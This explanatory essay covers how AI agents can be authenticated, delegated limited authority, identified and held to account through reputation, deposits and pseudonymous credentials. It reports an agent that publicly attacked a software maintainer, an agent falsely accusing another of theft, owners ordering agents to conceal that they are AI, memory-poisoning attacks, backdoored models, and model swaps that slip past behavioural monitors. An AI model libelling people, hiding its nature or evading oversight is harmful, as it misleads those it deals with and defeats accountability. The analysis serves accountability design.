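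*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a website to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The proposal would extend two systems already used across the web. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, for example so that an online calendar can read an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is.

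The agent requesting a $300 refund on its owner's television first needs a *key pair*, two long numbers that are mathematically related. The agent's software keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. It can use the private key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message. In practice, nobody can forge a signature without the private key.

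An agent seeking a refund can sign its requests to the shop's website. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already does this, and sites can check its signatures against a key that OpenAI publishes. But the key identifies only the product, so the shop can't tell from the signature whose refund it is or whether the owner approved it.

An agent needs an *access token* to show a site, such as a shop, whom it acts for. In the design by South and colleagues, the owner logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The owner then signs a delegation token that refers to two other tokens, one describing the owner and one describing the agent. The delegation token lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a site can check that it is still valid. The shop can then identify both the owner and the agent. It can also require whoever presents the token to sign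 with the agent's private key, so that a stolen token is useless by itself.

A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement that the agent carries. The owner's bank might sign one confirming that the agent belongs to a customer whose identity the bank has checked. The shop verifies the bank's signature without asking the bank about this visit, and the owner can disclose one fact from the credential and withhold the rest. South and colleagues note that OpenID Connect has better-tested support for practical matters such as renewing and cancelling tokens, and suggest combining it with verifiable credentials.

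Finally, the owner must be able to take the permission back, which is called *revocation*. Usually the issuer marks the token as invalid on a list. This works only if sites check the list, so tokens should also expire quickly.

The shop cannot tell from any of this whether the agent is behaving well. If the owner has authorised it to post reviews, a review that falsely accuses an employee of fraud will still have valid signatures. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which a token that permits an agent to read documents and send email also lets it email those documents to an outsider.

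Owners give instructions in ordinary language, but tokens need exact limits. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate an instruction such as "do not touch the financial folders" into rules, which the owner reviews before ordinary software enforces them. They acknowledge that the owner may miss a mistake in the translation, and that people who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading them. However, because the software enforces the rules, a blocked folder stays blocked even if someone tricks the agent.

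### Five hundred dollars and three agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose an owner allows an assistant to spend up to $500 on a trip. The assistant allows a travel company's agent to spend up to $300 of that on a hotel, and the company's agent finds a room for $280 and calls a payment agent. *Delegation* here means passing limited authority, first from the owner to an agent and then from one agent to another.

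*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, requires each step of such a chain to record the issuer, the giver and receiver of the permission, the time, and the permission itself. The table applies these fields to the trip and adds an expiry time, which South and colleagues recommend.

| | Owner to assistant | Assistant to travel agent | Travel agent to payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
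| Issuer | Owner's identity provider | Owner's identity provider | Travel company's server |
| Giver | Owner | Assistant | Travel agent |
| Receiver | Assistant | Travel agent | Payment agent |
| Time | Monday 9:00 | Monday 9:05 | Monday 9:20 |
| Permission | Spend up to $500 on the trip | Book a hotel for up to $300 | Pay one hotel $280, once |
| Expiry | Friday | Monday midnight | Monday 9:30 |

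Before accepting the money, the hotel's payment system checks that the times in the chain are in order, that it trusts each issuer, that the receiver of each permission is the giver of the next, and that no step permits more than the one before. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also has each giver sign its own step, and has the verifier check every step for revocation each time instead of relying on an earlier result. If the owner cancels the assistant's permission at 9:15, the payment at 9:20 fails, even though nobody has cancelled the travel agent's token.

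These checks alone would not keep the owner within budget. The assistant could authorize the travel agent to spend $300 and an agent that buys concert tickets to spend another $300. Both chains are valid because each amount is less than $500, but together they come to $600, so somebody has to keep a running total. In *Provable Authority* (2026), a central service reserves each amount against per-transaction and overall limits before issuing a single-use payment credential.

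Now suppose the assistant simply gives the travel agent its own token, and the travel agent passes it on to the payment agent. The payment still goes through, but the hotel sees only the assistant, with $500 to spend. The $300 limit no longer applies, so the travel agent could book a room for $450. If it did, the booking would be recorded as the assistant's, and the owner could stop the travel agent only by cancelling the assistant's permission as well. If the assistant had been using the owner's login from the start, the hotel could not even tell that an agent was involved. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this impersonation and argues that it destroys the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

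The established alternative is *token exchange*, in which an agent trades its token for a new one at an authorisation server. Researchers disagree about how much of the original chain the new token records. The standard allows each exchange to add an entry naming the agent involved, and *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a system that does this, so *AIP* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the new token has no record of the chain. But a server can leave the entries out. It can also grant the new token more permission than an intermediate agent ever held, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. A full record of the chain would then show who used the extra permission, but would not have prevented its use.

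Some token formats let the holder narrow a token's permissions. The holder of a *macaroon*, for instance, can add a restriction, such as "hotels only", that later recipients cannot remove. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) considers token exchange suitable where one organisation manages everything, and formats like macaroons better for looser networks.

Tracing a trip booking to a person is hard mainly because the booking crosses company boundaries. The hotel has to trust a server run by a travel company it may never have dealt with. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that let every service along a chain of several agents trace the authorisation back to a human. One of the newer proposals, *HDP* (2026), puts the whole chain into a single token that a site can verify without contacting anyone. This makes verification between companies easier, but the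 site won't learn if the owner has since cancelled the trip.

### What remains of an agent when its parts change

An AI assistant can change within days. Its owner may switch it to another company's model, and it may rewrite its own instructions. Tracing an act through a chain of tokens relies on the assistant staying the same.

Researchers have proposed giving agents lasting identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that a unique identifier could link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *AICID* (2026) presents a prototype identifier for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record holds a number, a name, the type of agent, the model and its version, the human operator and the published work. Such a record for MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, would have needed constant correction because the agent's owner kept switching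 models. Ash lost its memory, character and name in a single conversation while still running on the same machine.

Whether an agent that has changed is still the same agent depends on why someone is asking. A claimant seeking compensation needs to know who owned the agent at the time of the harm, and an unbroken record of its key and the key's owner is enough to establish that. Someone deciding whether to let the agent into a code repository needs to know its current model, instructions and memory, which can't be learned from the key. An investigator needs to know exactly which versions of these were in use when the harm happened.

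The comparison fails in one respect, because anyone with access to an agent's files can copy the agent, including its key. Two copies could act in different places with indistinguishable signatures. An identifier for agents therefore needs at least a protected key and a dated log of every change to the agent's parts. Whether to trust an agent because of what an earlier version did is a separate question about reputation.

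### A test with a swapped model

In October 2026, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, proposed a framework that covers both the key and the changeable parts. They call it ABCD, after its four layers:

- The *algorithmic fingerprint* includes a hash of the model's weights, which is a short code that changes if the weights do, along with the version and a snapshot of the configuration.
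- The *behavioural fingerprint* consists of measurements of the running agent, such as how fast it responds and how often it refuses a request.
- The *cryptographic identity* is an identifier that software derives from the agent's public key, so no central registrar has to assign it.
- *Delegation* records the owner, what the agent may do and for how long.

The worked example is a trading agent whose owner, Alice, permits it to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. An attacker secretly replaces the agent's model. The registered hash doesn't change, because it is only a record of the original model, and outsiders can't compute a new one without the weights. The framework therefore checks the agent's behaviour for signs of the swap.

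The agent's response time has averaged 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The framework alerts Alice when the time differs from this average by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. With the new model, the time rises to 280 milliseconds, so she gets an alert. A rise to 230 would have been too small to trigger one.

Ramil and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not run an experiment. They prove that the framework detects any swap that pushes a monitored measurement past its tolerance, which is close to true by definition. They acknowledge that the framework misses swaps that stay within every tolerance, and that a slow network can cause a false alarm. Monitoring more measurements or tightening the tolerances would catch more swaps but would also cause more false alarms.

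The matplotlib attack would be a harder test. If somebody adds "Don't stand down" to an agent's persona file, its response time probably won't change, and its refusal rate may not either. The configuration snapshot would differ from the registered one, but only a person or program able to read the current file would notice. The hash of the weights also helps little with an agent that rents its model over the internet, because the agent's owner never has the weights.

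Sharif (2026) suggests a more direct check in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft with no official status. The system running the model would sign every output, tying each piece of text to a particular model version. A swapped model would then be detectable if platforms required the signature and the signer was honest. Shambaugh could also have learned from the signature which company's model wrote the attack on him.

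Alice's alert is useful only if she can act on it in time. In the example, she revokes the agent's permission while a $50,000 trade is pending on a blockchain. The framework delays large trades by 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. She can therefore stop the trade if she sends the revocation within the first 44 blocks, or roughly nine minutes, but an owner who is asleep would miss that window.

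The delegation layer is meant to prevent Alice from later disowning the agent, since her key signed the record that makes her its owner. Ramil and colleagues call this "mathematical non-repudiation", but the signature shows only that somebody used her key, and she could say it was a thief. They concede that the framework cannot compel an owner to pay anything beyond collateral set aside in advance. "Alice" may also be a pseudonym, in which case the record leads only to another key.

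### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. For seven, the developers published both a stable name that the agent gives to websites and the internet addresses it uses, so that a site could check the agent's identity. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

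The Index relies on public documents and correspondence with the developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments. The team did not test the agents, so some may disclose more or less than their makers documented. The Index also counts products rather than visits, and it was finished before Muse and Dots existed.

*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a more recent figure from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots. Arkose reported that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate between July and September 2026 carried no verified identity disclosure. The company has a commercial interest in making agents look hard to identify. It drew the data from its own customers' logins, registrations and checkouts, and published only shares and multiples, so outsiders cannot check the totals.

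Hinton (2026), in *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are*, explains that the other 2.3% carried a signature under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The 97.7% figure therefore measures missing signatures, and would include any agent that announced itself honestly without one. Even the signatures identified only the company that operates the agent. Arkose's chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, told Hinton that full verification would also require proof that a specific customer had delegated the task.

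ChatGPT Agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only agent to sign at scale. If it signed its legitimate sessions at the same rate, it made up at most about 3% of the legitimate total (2.3% divided by 0.784). The overall figure of 2.3% is therefore low mostly because other makers don't sign their agents' sessions, and it could rise quickly if a large maker started.

Makers of AI agents have reasons not to declare them to websites. A site that can recognise an agent can also block it, or show it something different from what it shows people. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that declaring themselves will remain a liability for most agents until they can prove what they are. Perplexity has argued that its assistants work "just like a human assistant" and needn't follow the rules that sites set for crawlers. Owners may also prefer their agents to be undeclared, and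 one of OpenClaw's sample orders forbids the agent to identify itself as AI.

Legitimate agents also come under suspicion when they are hard to recognize. Instinct, a personal agent, keeps changing the device details and networks it appears to use, as attackers do. Arkose rated 96.8% of Instinct's sessions as medium or high risk, although it linked none of them to an attack. It gave those ratings to 24.9% of sessions from Muse, which looks much the same from one visit to the next.

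Signing would not show what an owner asked for. Hinton reports that Meta plans to encrypt Muse so that even Meta cannot read a user's instructions. If Muse libels someone, the platform would know which product did it, but the only copy of the instructions might be on the owner's phone.

### Who gets to know the owner's name

If every agent had to name its owner to every site, people would lose a great deal of privacy. Someone who sent an agent to compare divorce lawyers or look up symptoms of an illness would not want their name attached to the search. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could follow an agent from site to site and build a profile of its owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

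A site rarely needs to know the name of an agent's owner. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that agents should be able to show they are authorised without, by default, identifying the individual who authorised them. A bank or phone company could check the owner's identity once and issue a credential under a pseudonym, using a different pseudonym for each site so that sites cannot compare records. The site would learn that the agent has a real owner whose identity the issuer knows. If the agent then libelled someone, the victim could ask a court to order the issuer to reveal the name, under the safeguards American courts already give anonymous defendants. The cryptography goes back decades. In 1991, David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described *group signatures*, which let any member of a group sign anonymously while one designated party can find out who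 signed.

This would have helped Shambaugh, because a court order to the issuer would have identified a person, not just an email address. He would still have had to pay a lawyer and persuade a judge to grant it.

If agents' owners are anonymous but their names can be revealed, everyone has to trust whoever can reveal them. A thief, a dishonest employee or a government that dislikes criticism could use the same records. South Korea tried a cruder version with people, requiring large websites from 2007 to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two services, Nate and Cyworld, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the law down. Splitting the power between two organisations, so that neither can reveal a name alone, would protect owners against a thief or a corrupt employee, but not against a government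 that can give orders to both.

Platforms would also have to decide which issuers to accept. An issuer in a country that ignores foreign courts is useless to a victim elsewhere, and a platform that accepts only banks shuts out people without bank accounts.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with identifiers. They consider identifiers most warranted where agents make payments or contact real people, and would still let agents without them use services, perhaps at a slower rate. This sensibly protects ordinary browsing but does less for victims of libel, because even a slowed agent can do the damage with a single post.

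A stricter compromise would let agents read anonymously but require a pseudonymous credential before they publish anything or write to strangers. Strangers could then find the owner when they are most likely to need to, and people could still look up a divorce lawyer without identifying themselves. Platforms would struggle to enforce the rule against agents that pass for human users, as at least six products in the Index could. The rule would also not cover an agent that blogs on a server its owner rents, where the best remaining clue to the owner might be the name on the hosting bill.

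## How reputation can discipline behaviour, and what cheap identities do to it

Even when nobody can find an agent's owner, a website can record what an account did and refuse to deal with it again. If the website shares that record with others, the account acquires a *reputation*, a set of beliefs about it based on reports of its past conduct. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that reputation is both information, because it helps people predict how someone will behave, and a sanction, because misconduct loses the offender future business. On eBay, sellers with strong records can charge more than others. Uber may remove a driver whose rating falls below a set level.

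Reputation is an attractive way to discipline agents that nobody supervises, because the people who deal with an agent see some of what it does even when its owner doesn't. A shop that catches an agent making false refund claims can warn other shops without identifying the owner, hiring a lawyer or waiting for a regulator. An owner who never reads the logs may still notice when shops start refusing to deal with the agent.

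Reputation protects strangers less than it protects customers. If a travel company's agent falsely calls a tour guide a thief, the guide isn't a customer and has no business to withdraw. The company loses business only if its customers or the hotels find out that the accusation was false and care about it.

### How widely a record has to be known

People often help someone who can't return the favour, partly because others may hear of it and treat them better. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when it can last. In their simplest model, two people who will never meet again are paired at random. One can help the other, losing *c* so that the other gains *b*. Some people never help. The rest, the "discriminators", know a given person's record with probability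 *q*. They refuse to help anyone they know refused the last request for help, and they help everyone else, including people whose record they don't know.

Cooperation can survive in this model only if *q* is greater than *c*/*b*. Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 4. Someone who refuses to help saves 1 unit, but the next person in a position to help them knows about the refusal with probability *q* and, if so, withholds help worth 4. The expected loss is therefore 4*q*, which exceeds the saving of 1 only if *q* is above 0.25.

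People must also stay around long enough for their records to affect how others treat them. The average number of rounds has to exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With the same costs and benefits, the threshold is 3 rounds if *q* is 0.5 and 11 if *q* is 0.3. There must also be enough discriminators at the start, because one person's refusal to help cheats has little effect if everybody else helps them, or if nobody helps anyone.

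Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations in which about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each encounter, whatever the size of the group. Averaged over time, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. In a larger group, each onlooker was less likely to be the person who later dealt with the player they had watched.

The model applies roughly to agents if "helping" means doing a job honestly when cheating would be easier. Suppose an agent picks at random among ten shops, each of which keeps its records to itself. After cheating one shop, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of visiting the same shop next, so *q* is 0.1 and cheating is more profitable than honesty. If the cheated shop shares its records with two others, *q* rises to 0.3. That is above the threshold of 0.25, but honesty is more profitable only for agents that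 expect to stay in business for more than 11 rounds.

So *q* falls when a platform doesn't share complaints or can't tell one agent from another, but not when an owner is inattentive. Most agents don't sign their requests, so a shop that lost money to one last week may not recognise it today.

A simple score can also punish the wrong person. If every refusal counts against someone, people lose standing by refusing to help a known cheat. Under such a score, Scott Shambaugh would have lost standing for closing a pull request that his project's rules required him to close. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, describe a proof that only 8 of 4,096 possible strategies are stable under certain conditions. All eight distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, almost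 everyone cooperates once a whole population adopts one of them. But to judge whether a refusal was justified, an onlooker must also know the record of the person refused, which is difficult where records are already scarce.

In practice, cruder systems do fairly well. Nowak and Sigmund think eBay's ratings, which add or subtract a point after each sale, are good enough for building reputations and reasonably hard to manipulate. They also review experiments in which many people became more than twice as likely to give money to a stranger when they knew others would hear about it. Neither the people in these experiments nor those in the 1998 model can discard their records partway through. Someone who can change names at will need not worry about *q*, because a new name has no record for anyone to know.

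### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can change their names freely. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. Cheating therefore yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other person does. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each period, some members leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

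When names are permanent, the group can cooperate almost all the time if members follow the rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke it in the previous period. A cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period. When names are free, the cheat comes back under a new name and avoids that loss.

The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats. In theory that deters everyone, but a single malicious member, or an honest one who makes a mistake, would end cooperation for the whole group.

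Treating newcomers badly does deter people from cheating and returning under a new identity. Newcomers must cooperate with established members, who sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the group leaves in each period, established members must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Someone who cheats then gains 1, but has a 90% chance of still being there in the next period. Starting again as a newcomer leaves them 1.9 worse off on average if that is a period when established members cheat newcomers. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 1.9 × 0.58, or almost exactly 1, which cancels the gain from cheating.

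The average member's income falls from 1 to about 0.95 per period. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. The 5% loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong, and it grows with turnover, to about 11% if a fifth of the members leave each period. Turnover among AI agents may well be high, since an owner can create one for a single job. In Moltbook's first weeks, almost every agent there was a newcomer.

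In practice, newcomers' dues take many forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and among people who trade playing cards by post, the one without a reputation sends their card first. A website could similarly make a new agent wait longer for its money or limit it to small jobs. By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, low prices are less wasteful than small jobs, because the customer gains what the newcomer gives up. But their model leaves out people outside the transaction. Working at a discount doesn't stop a new agent from libelling them, whereas a temporary ban on posting in public does.

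### When a good record becomes worth cashing in

Dues give an agent a reason to keep a good name, but customers entrust more money to an agent with a good name, so it has more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask in *Tempting the Agent* which of these effects matters more. They mainly have in mind markets that run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, gives each agent a register entry that customers can attach feedback to, but does not tie the entry to a real person. Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that anyone can create an identity on a blockchain without asking permission, by generating a pair of cryptographic keys.

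In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent's record consists of a score and the amount of evidence behind it. A perfect score from three customers attracts less business than the same score from three thousand. In every period there is a choice:

- *Keep the record.* The agent does the work and earns a fee, *f*, on each dollar of business. It can also spend money on quality, which improves its score later.
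- *Abandon the record.* The agent takes a share, *θ*, of each dollar that customers have entrusted to it, pays a fixed cost to start again, and continues with a much poorer record.

The paper treats the agent as the one who chooses. For today's software, it is more natural to assume that the owner weighs the gains and losses, and the argument then doesn't depend on whether a language model itself responds to sanctions. Another number, *β*, measures how much the owner cares about the future. If *β* is 0.9, a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents now.

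A better record is always worth at least as much to its holder as a worse one, but it does not always make cheating less tempting. When records change very slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation if *θ*(1 − *β*) is greater than *f*.

In the paper's baseline, an honest agent earns 6 cents per dollar of business and one that steals takes 70 cents. If *β* is 0.9, an endless stream of 6-cent fees is worth 60 cents today, which is less than the 70 cents from stealing, so every extra dollar of business makes theft more attractive. If *β* is 0.95, the same stream is worth $1.20, so extra business makes honesty more attractive.

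At a *β* of 0.9, having to start again still deters agents with little business from stealing. With the baseline figures, the paper's formula implies that an agent gains more by stealing than by staying honest once it has more than about 45% of the most business it could have. The customers most at risk would be those who had chosen an agent for its excellent record.

This pattern is clear only when records change slowly. Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically for faster-changing records and found that a better record can raise the temptation for some agents and lower it for others.

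They also find that forcing a cheat to start again under a new name is generally a stronger deterrent than letting it continue under the old one, which seems to contradict Friedman and Resnick. In their model, a damaged name keeps the evidence it has built up, so business recovers fairly quickly, whereas a new name starts with almost no business. But each version of the model imposes one of these outcomes on the cheat, while a real owner could choose the less damaging one. The result is a good argument for platforms to make bad marks count heavily and to give new names very little trust, but it doesn't show that free names are harmless.

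The model also assumes that customers are all alike and that their feedback is never mistaken or dishonest. It assumes that nobody runs several agents at once or uses fake identities to praise their own agents (a Sybil attack), and that every theft damages the record. The figures are illustrative and don't come from a real market.

For the cases described so far, the model's biggest omission is probably harm that makes nobody any money. The model's agent cheats because cheating is profitable. The agent that attacked Shambaugh earned nothing from it, as far as anyone knows, and many agents that cause harm are clumsily trying to finish a task. A bad record can still warn people about such an agent, but it will change the owner's behaviour only if the owner wants something that a good record brings.

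### Thirty short of honesty

A simpler example, with invented figures and no discounting of future earnings, shows how large a penalty has to be. An honest agent earns 10 per period. It can cheat once for an extra 60, after which its customers leave and its owner brings it back under a new name. As a newcomer it earns 4 per period for five periods, and then 10 again.

| | Period 1 | Periods 2 to 6 | Total |
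|---|---|---|---|
| Stays honest | 10 | 5 × 10 | 60 |
| Cheats, no deposit | 10 + 60 | 5 × 4 | 90 |
| Cheats and loses a deposit of 31 | 10 + 60 − 31 | 5 × 4 | 59 |

Starting again under a new name costs the owner 6 per period for five periods, or 30 in all. Cheating brings in 60, so the owner gains 30 overall and can cheat again once the new name is established. A deposit that the owner forfeits for cheating has to be larger than 30 to make cheating unprofitable.

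Longer dues would also work, but newcomers would have to earn only 4 per period for more than ten periods, so every honest newcomer would lose more than 60. If the name were permanent and customers never came back after the agent cheated, the owner would lose 10 in every later period. Cheating would then be profitable only for an agent with fewer than six periods left to run.

All of this assumes that customers always notice cheating. If they detect only half of it, the owner has an even chance of losing nothing, and the deposit has to exceed 90 instead of 30. Poor information therefore weakens reputation and also makes the deposit, the obvious substitute for it, more expensive.

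### Deposits, entry fees and verified owners

An honest owner eventually gets a *deposit* back, so it burdens newcomers less than dues do. But if the money tied up in it could have earned 3% per period elsewhere, a deposit of 31 costs the owner 0.93 per period, almost a tenth of what the agent earns. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on deposits, or accepting assets that have few other uses. They also find that larger deposits can lead honest agents to spend less on quality, because each new customer brings in less profit.

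Deposits still look worthwhile where agents handle other people's money. In the slow-changing version of the model, with *β* at 0.9 and a cost of capital of 3% per period, a deposit of 10 cents for each dollar of business is enough to make honesty more profitable than theft at every level of reputation. The deposit can be much smaller than the 70 cents a thief could take because the fees and the cost of starting again already provide most of the deterrent.

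The harder problem is who decides that an owner should lose the deposit. Friedman and Resnick note that this takes a central authority, which many people online distrust. A missing payment is easy enough to check, but a claim that an agent behaved badly often isn't. In the laboratory trial described earlier, an unknown agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for a theft Ash had not committed. If such a listing could cost Ash's owner a deposit, false accusations would become an easy way to hurt a competitor. Any fair scheme would have to pay someone to hear both sides.

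Libel raises a different problem because the agent holds no money on which to base the deposit. A percentage of the business handled by the agent that attacked Shambaugh would have been zero. A platform could require a flat deposit before an agent may post in public, but any amount large enough to worry a company would probably stop most hobbyists.

Xu proposes letting agents without money pledge their reputation, which they would lose if they defaulted on a loan. This would help honest newcomers least, because they have no reputation to pledge. It also adds little where a new identity is cheap. In the example above, the record is worth only the 30 it costs to replace, and the owner was already going to give it up to gain 60.

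An *entry fee* for each new name avoids the need for a judge. In the example, the fee would have to be more than 30 if newcomers still earned only 4 per period at first, or more than 60 if they earned 10 from the start. An honest owner would pay it once. But someone who wanted an agent for a job lasting two periods would earn 8 in the first case and 20 in the second, less than the fee either way, so they wouldn't create one. This drawback matters more for agents than for the people Friedman and Resnick had in mind, because it is sensible to make an agent for one job and then delete it.

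The same fee is also a greater burden on poor participants than on wealthy ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to the poor as to the wealthy. A fee high enough to keep the wealthy honest excludes the poor altogether, and a fee set in between may exclude some of the poor and still fail to deter the richest. Returning the fees to all participants would reduce this problem, but some would then stay just to collect their share. The gap in wealth between a company with ten thousand agents and a student with one is at least as large as the gap in that example.

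The remaining option is to *verify owners* so that they can't come back under another name. This need not reveal who they are. Ford and Strauss argue that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receive one virtual persona.

Friedman and Resnick suggest using a cryptographic method called a blind signature to limit each person to one certified pseudonym on a site. It works like a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant puts a new pseudonym in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name. An intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym. The applicant can then show the site a certified pseudonym that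 even the intermediary can't connect to a name. Everyone can still use uncertified names, but other people have good reason to distrust those names.

In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without shutting out poor participants. Because certified newcomers really are new, they no longer suffer for other people's misconduct.

It also has drawbacks. Each site or group of sites can have only one intermediary, unless competing intermediaries share their lists of applicants, so somebody has to keep a monopolist from overcharging. People can borrow or buy other people's identities. In many countries, anyone can also register a new company for a modest fee, so if a scheme verified only the company's name, anyone could get a fresh start by paying that fee.

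Someone also has to decide what each pseudonym covers. If an owner uses one pseudonym for every shop on the web, every shop can see a bad record, and *q* is high. But the shops can also combine their records to work out what that person buys. Some of the privacy proposals in the previous section give each owner a different pseudonym for every site. This prevents such tracking, but each site then has to find out about a cheat for itself. A separate pseudonym for each kind of activity, such as selling goods or contributing code, seems a reasonable compromise.

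For agents, the certificate should belong to the owner and cover all the agents that owner runs. Otherwise an owner whose certified agent misbehaved could switch to a spare. Shared certification also makes the sanction much stronger, since one agent's misconduct would damage the standing of the owner's other agents. It might be too harsh on a large company, where one faulty agent among thousands is almost inevitable, so a fair record would also have to show how many jobs went well.

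With blind signatures, the intermediary knows who has applied but not which pseudonym each applicant uses, so it cannot help a libel victim identify the person behind one. In the pseudonymous credentials described earlier, the issuer keeps the owner's name and a court can order its release. The person who ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh could have opened another GitHub account the same afternoon. Under Friedman and Resnick's scheme, the intermediary would have recognised the applicant and refused to certify a second pseudonym for GitHub. But it could not have told a court which applicant was behind the first one, so Shambaugh would still have had nobody to sue.

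## Can a language-model agent have a reputation at all?

Reputation systems assume that past ratings help predict what the holder of a name will do next, and that the holder wants to keep a good name. In a paper presented in June 2026 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Hu and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds for language-model agents. They argue that even if every agent had one permanent name, its owner could replace everything behind the name overnight, and the agent would not mind a bad rating. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and that rules should constrain agents before and during their actions instead.

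*Synergy* (2026), which describes a design for a general-purpose agent, instead treats a lasting identity as something engineers can and should build. Without one, "every interaction starts from zero" and nobody can delegate to an agent based on its track record.

### Eight conditions and a body

Hu and colleagues draw on biology, game theory and economics to identify eight conditions they consider necessary for reputation to work. A human bookkeeper meets all of them without trying. The last column lists the features of agents that they think break each condition.

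| Condition | For a human bookkeeper | What breaks it in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The same person is there next year | Interchangeable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Someone careful this year will probably be careful next year | Interchangeable parts, changeable persona |
| Iteration | The same person keeps taking on work | Interchangeable parts, changeable persona |
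| Memory | Bookkeeper and clients both remember a missed deadline | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Observability | Clients see the work or hear about it | Interchangeable parts, changeable persona |
| Sanction sensitivity | Losing clients hurts | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Interchangeable parts, easy copying |
| Social learning | Other bookkeepers hear what happened and take more care | Detachable memory, easy copying |

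They trace all eight conditions to the human body. A person has a single body that lasts, has no duplicate and suffers the consequences of what the person did. Agents have no body, and the way people build them undermines every condition, so reputation cannot regulate their behavior.

This list of conditions is stricter than some of the theory behind it. Hu and colleagues call costly identity formally necessary, but in Friedman and Resnick's model, free names reduce the average member's income by only about 5%, so reputation still works without that condition, though less well. Most of the other conditions are also matters of degree, so it matters how far agents fall short of each.

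### A thousand good ratings and a new model

Imagine an agent that pays invoices for small firms and has earned a thousand good ratings.

An agent's owner can change its model, instructions, memory or tools separately. If the owner of an agent with a thousand ratings switches it to a cheaper model, customers still see the same name and ratings, although all the ratings are for the old model's work.

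An owner can change an agent's persona by editing one line of its instructions, so that an agent that used to query odd invoices now pays them as fast as it can. Personas can also shift without an edit. Hu and colleagues cite research in which therapy-like and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that keeping a persona's description in the model's context isn't enough to preserve the persona. After the researchers deliberately disrupted it, a conversation could seem to recover while the agent still wasn't speaking as that persona.

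An agent's memory can be erased or replaced. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice, gets a bad review and saves a note to check new bank details by phone. A month later, its owner restores an old backup to fix an unrelated fault. The note is gone, and the agent pays the next forged invoice too. Outsiders can also tamper with memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries.

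Agents are easy to copy. Suppose a former employee copies an agent's files and runs a version that sends every fiftieth payment to his own account. In a short trial, the copy works just like the original, so customers who trusted the original trust the copy too.

These are real weaknesses, but Hu and colleagues go too far when they call an agent's reputation score systematically misleading rather than noisy. They rely partly on experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and later safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Those experiments prove that such an agent is possible, but not that the invoice agent is likely to be one.

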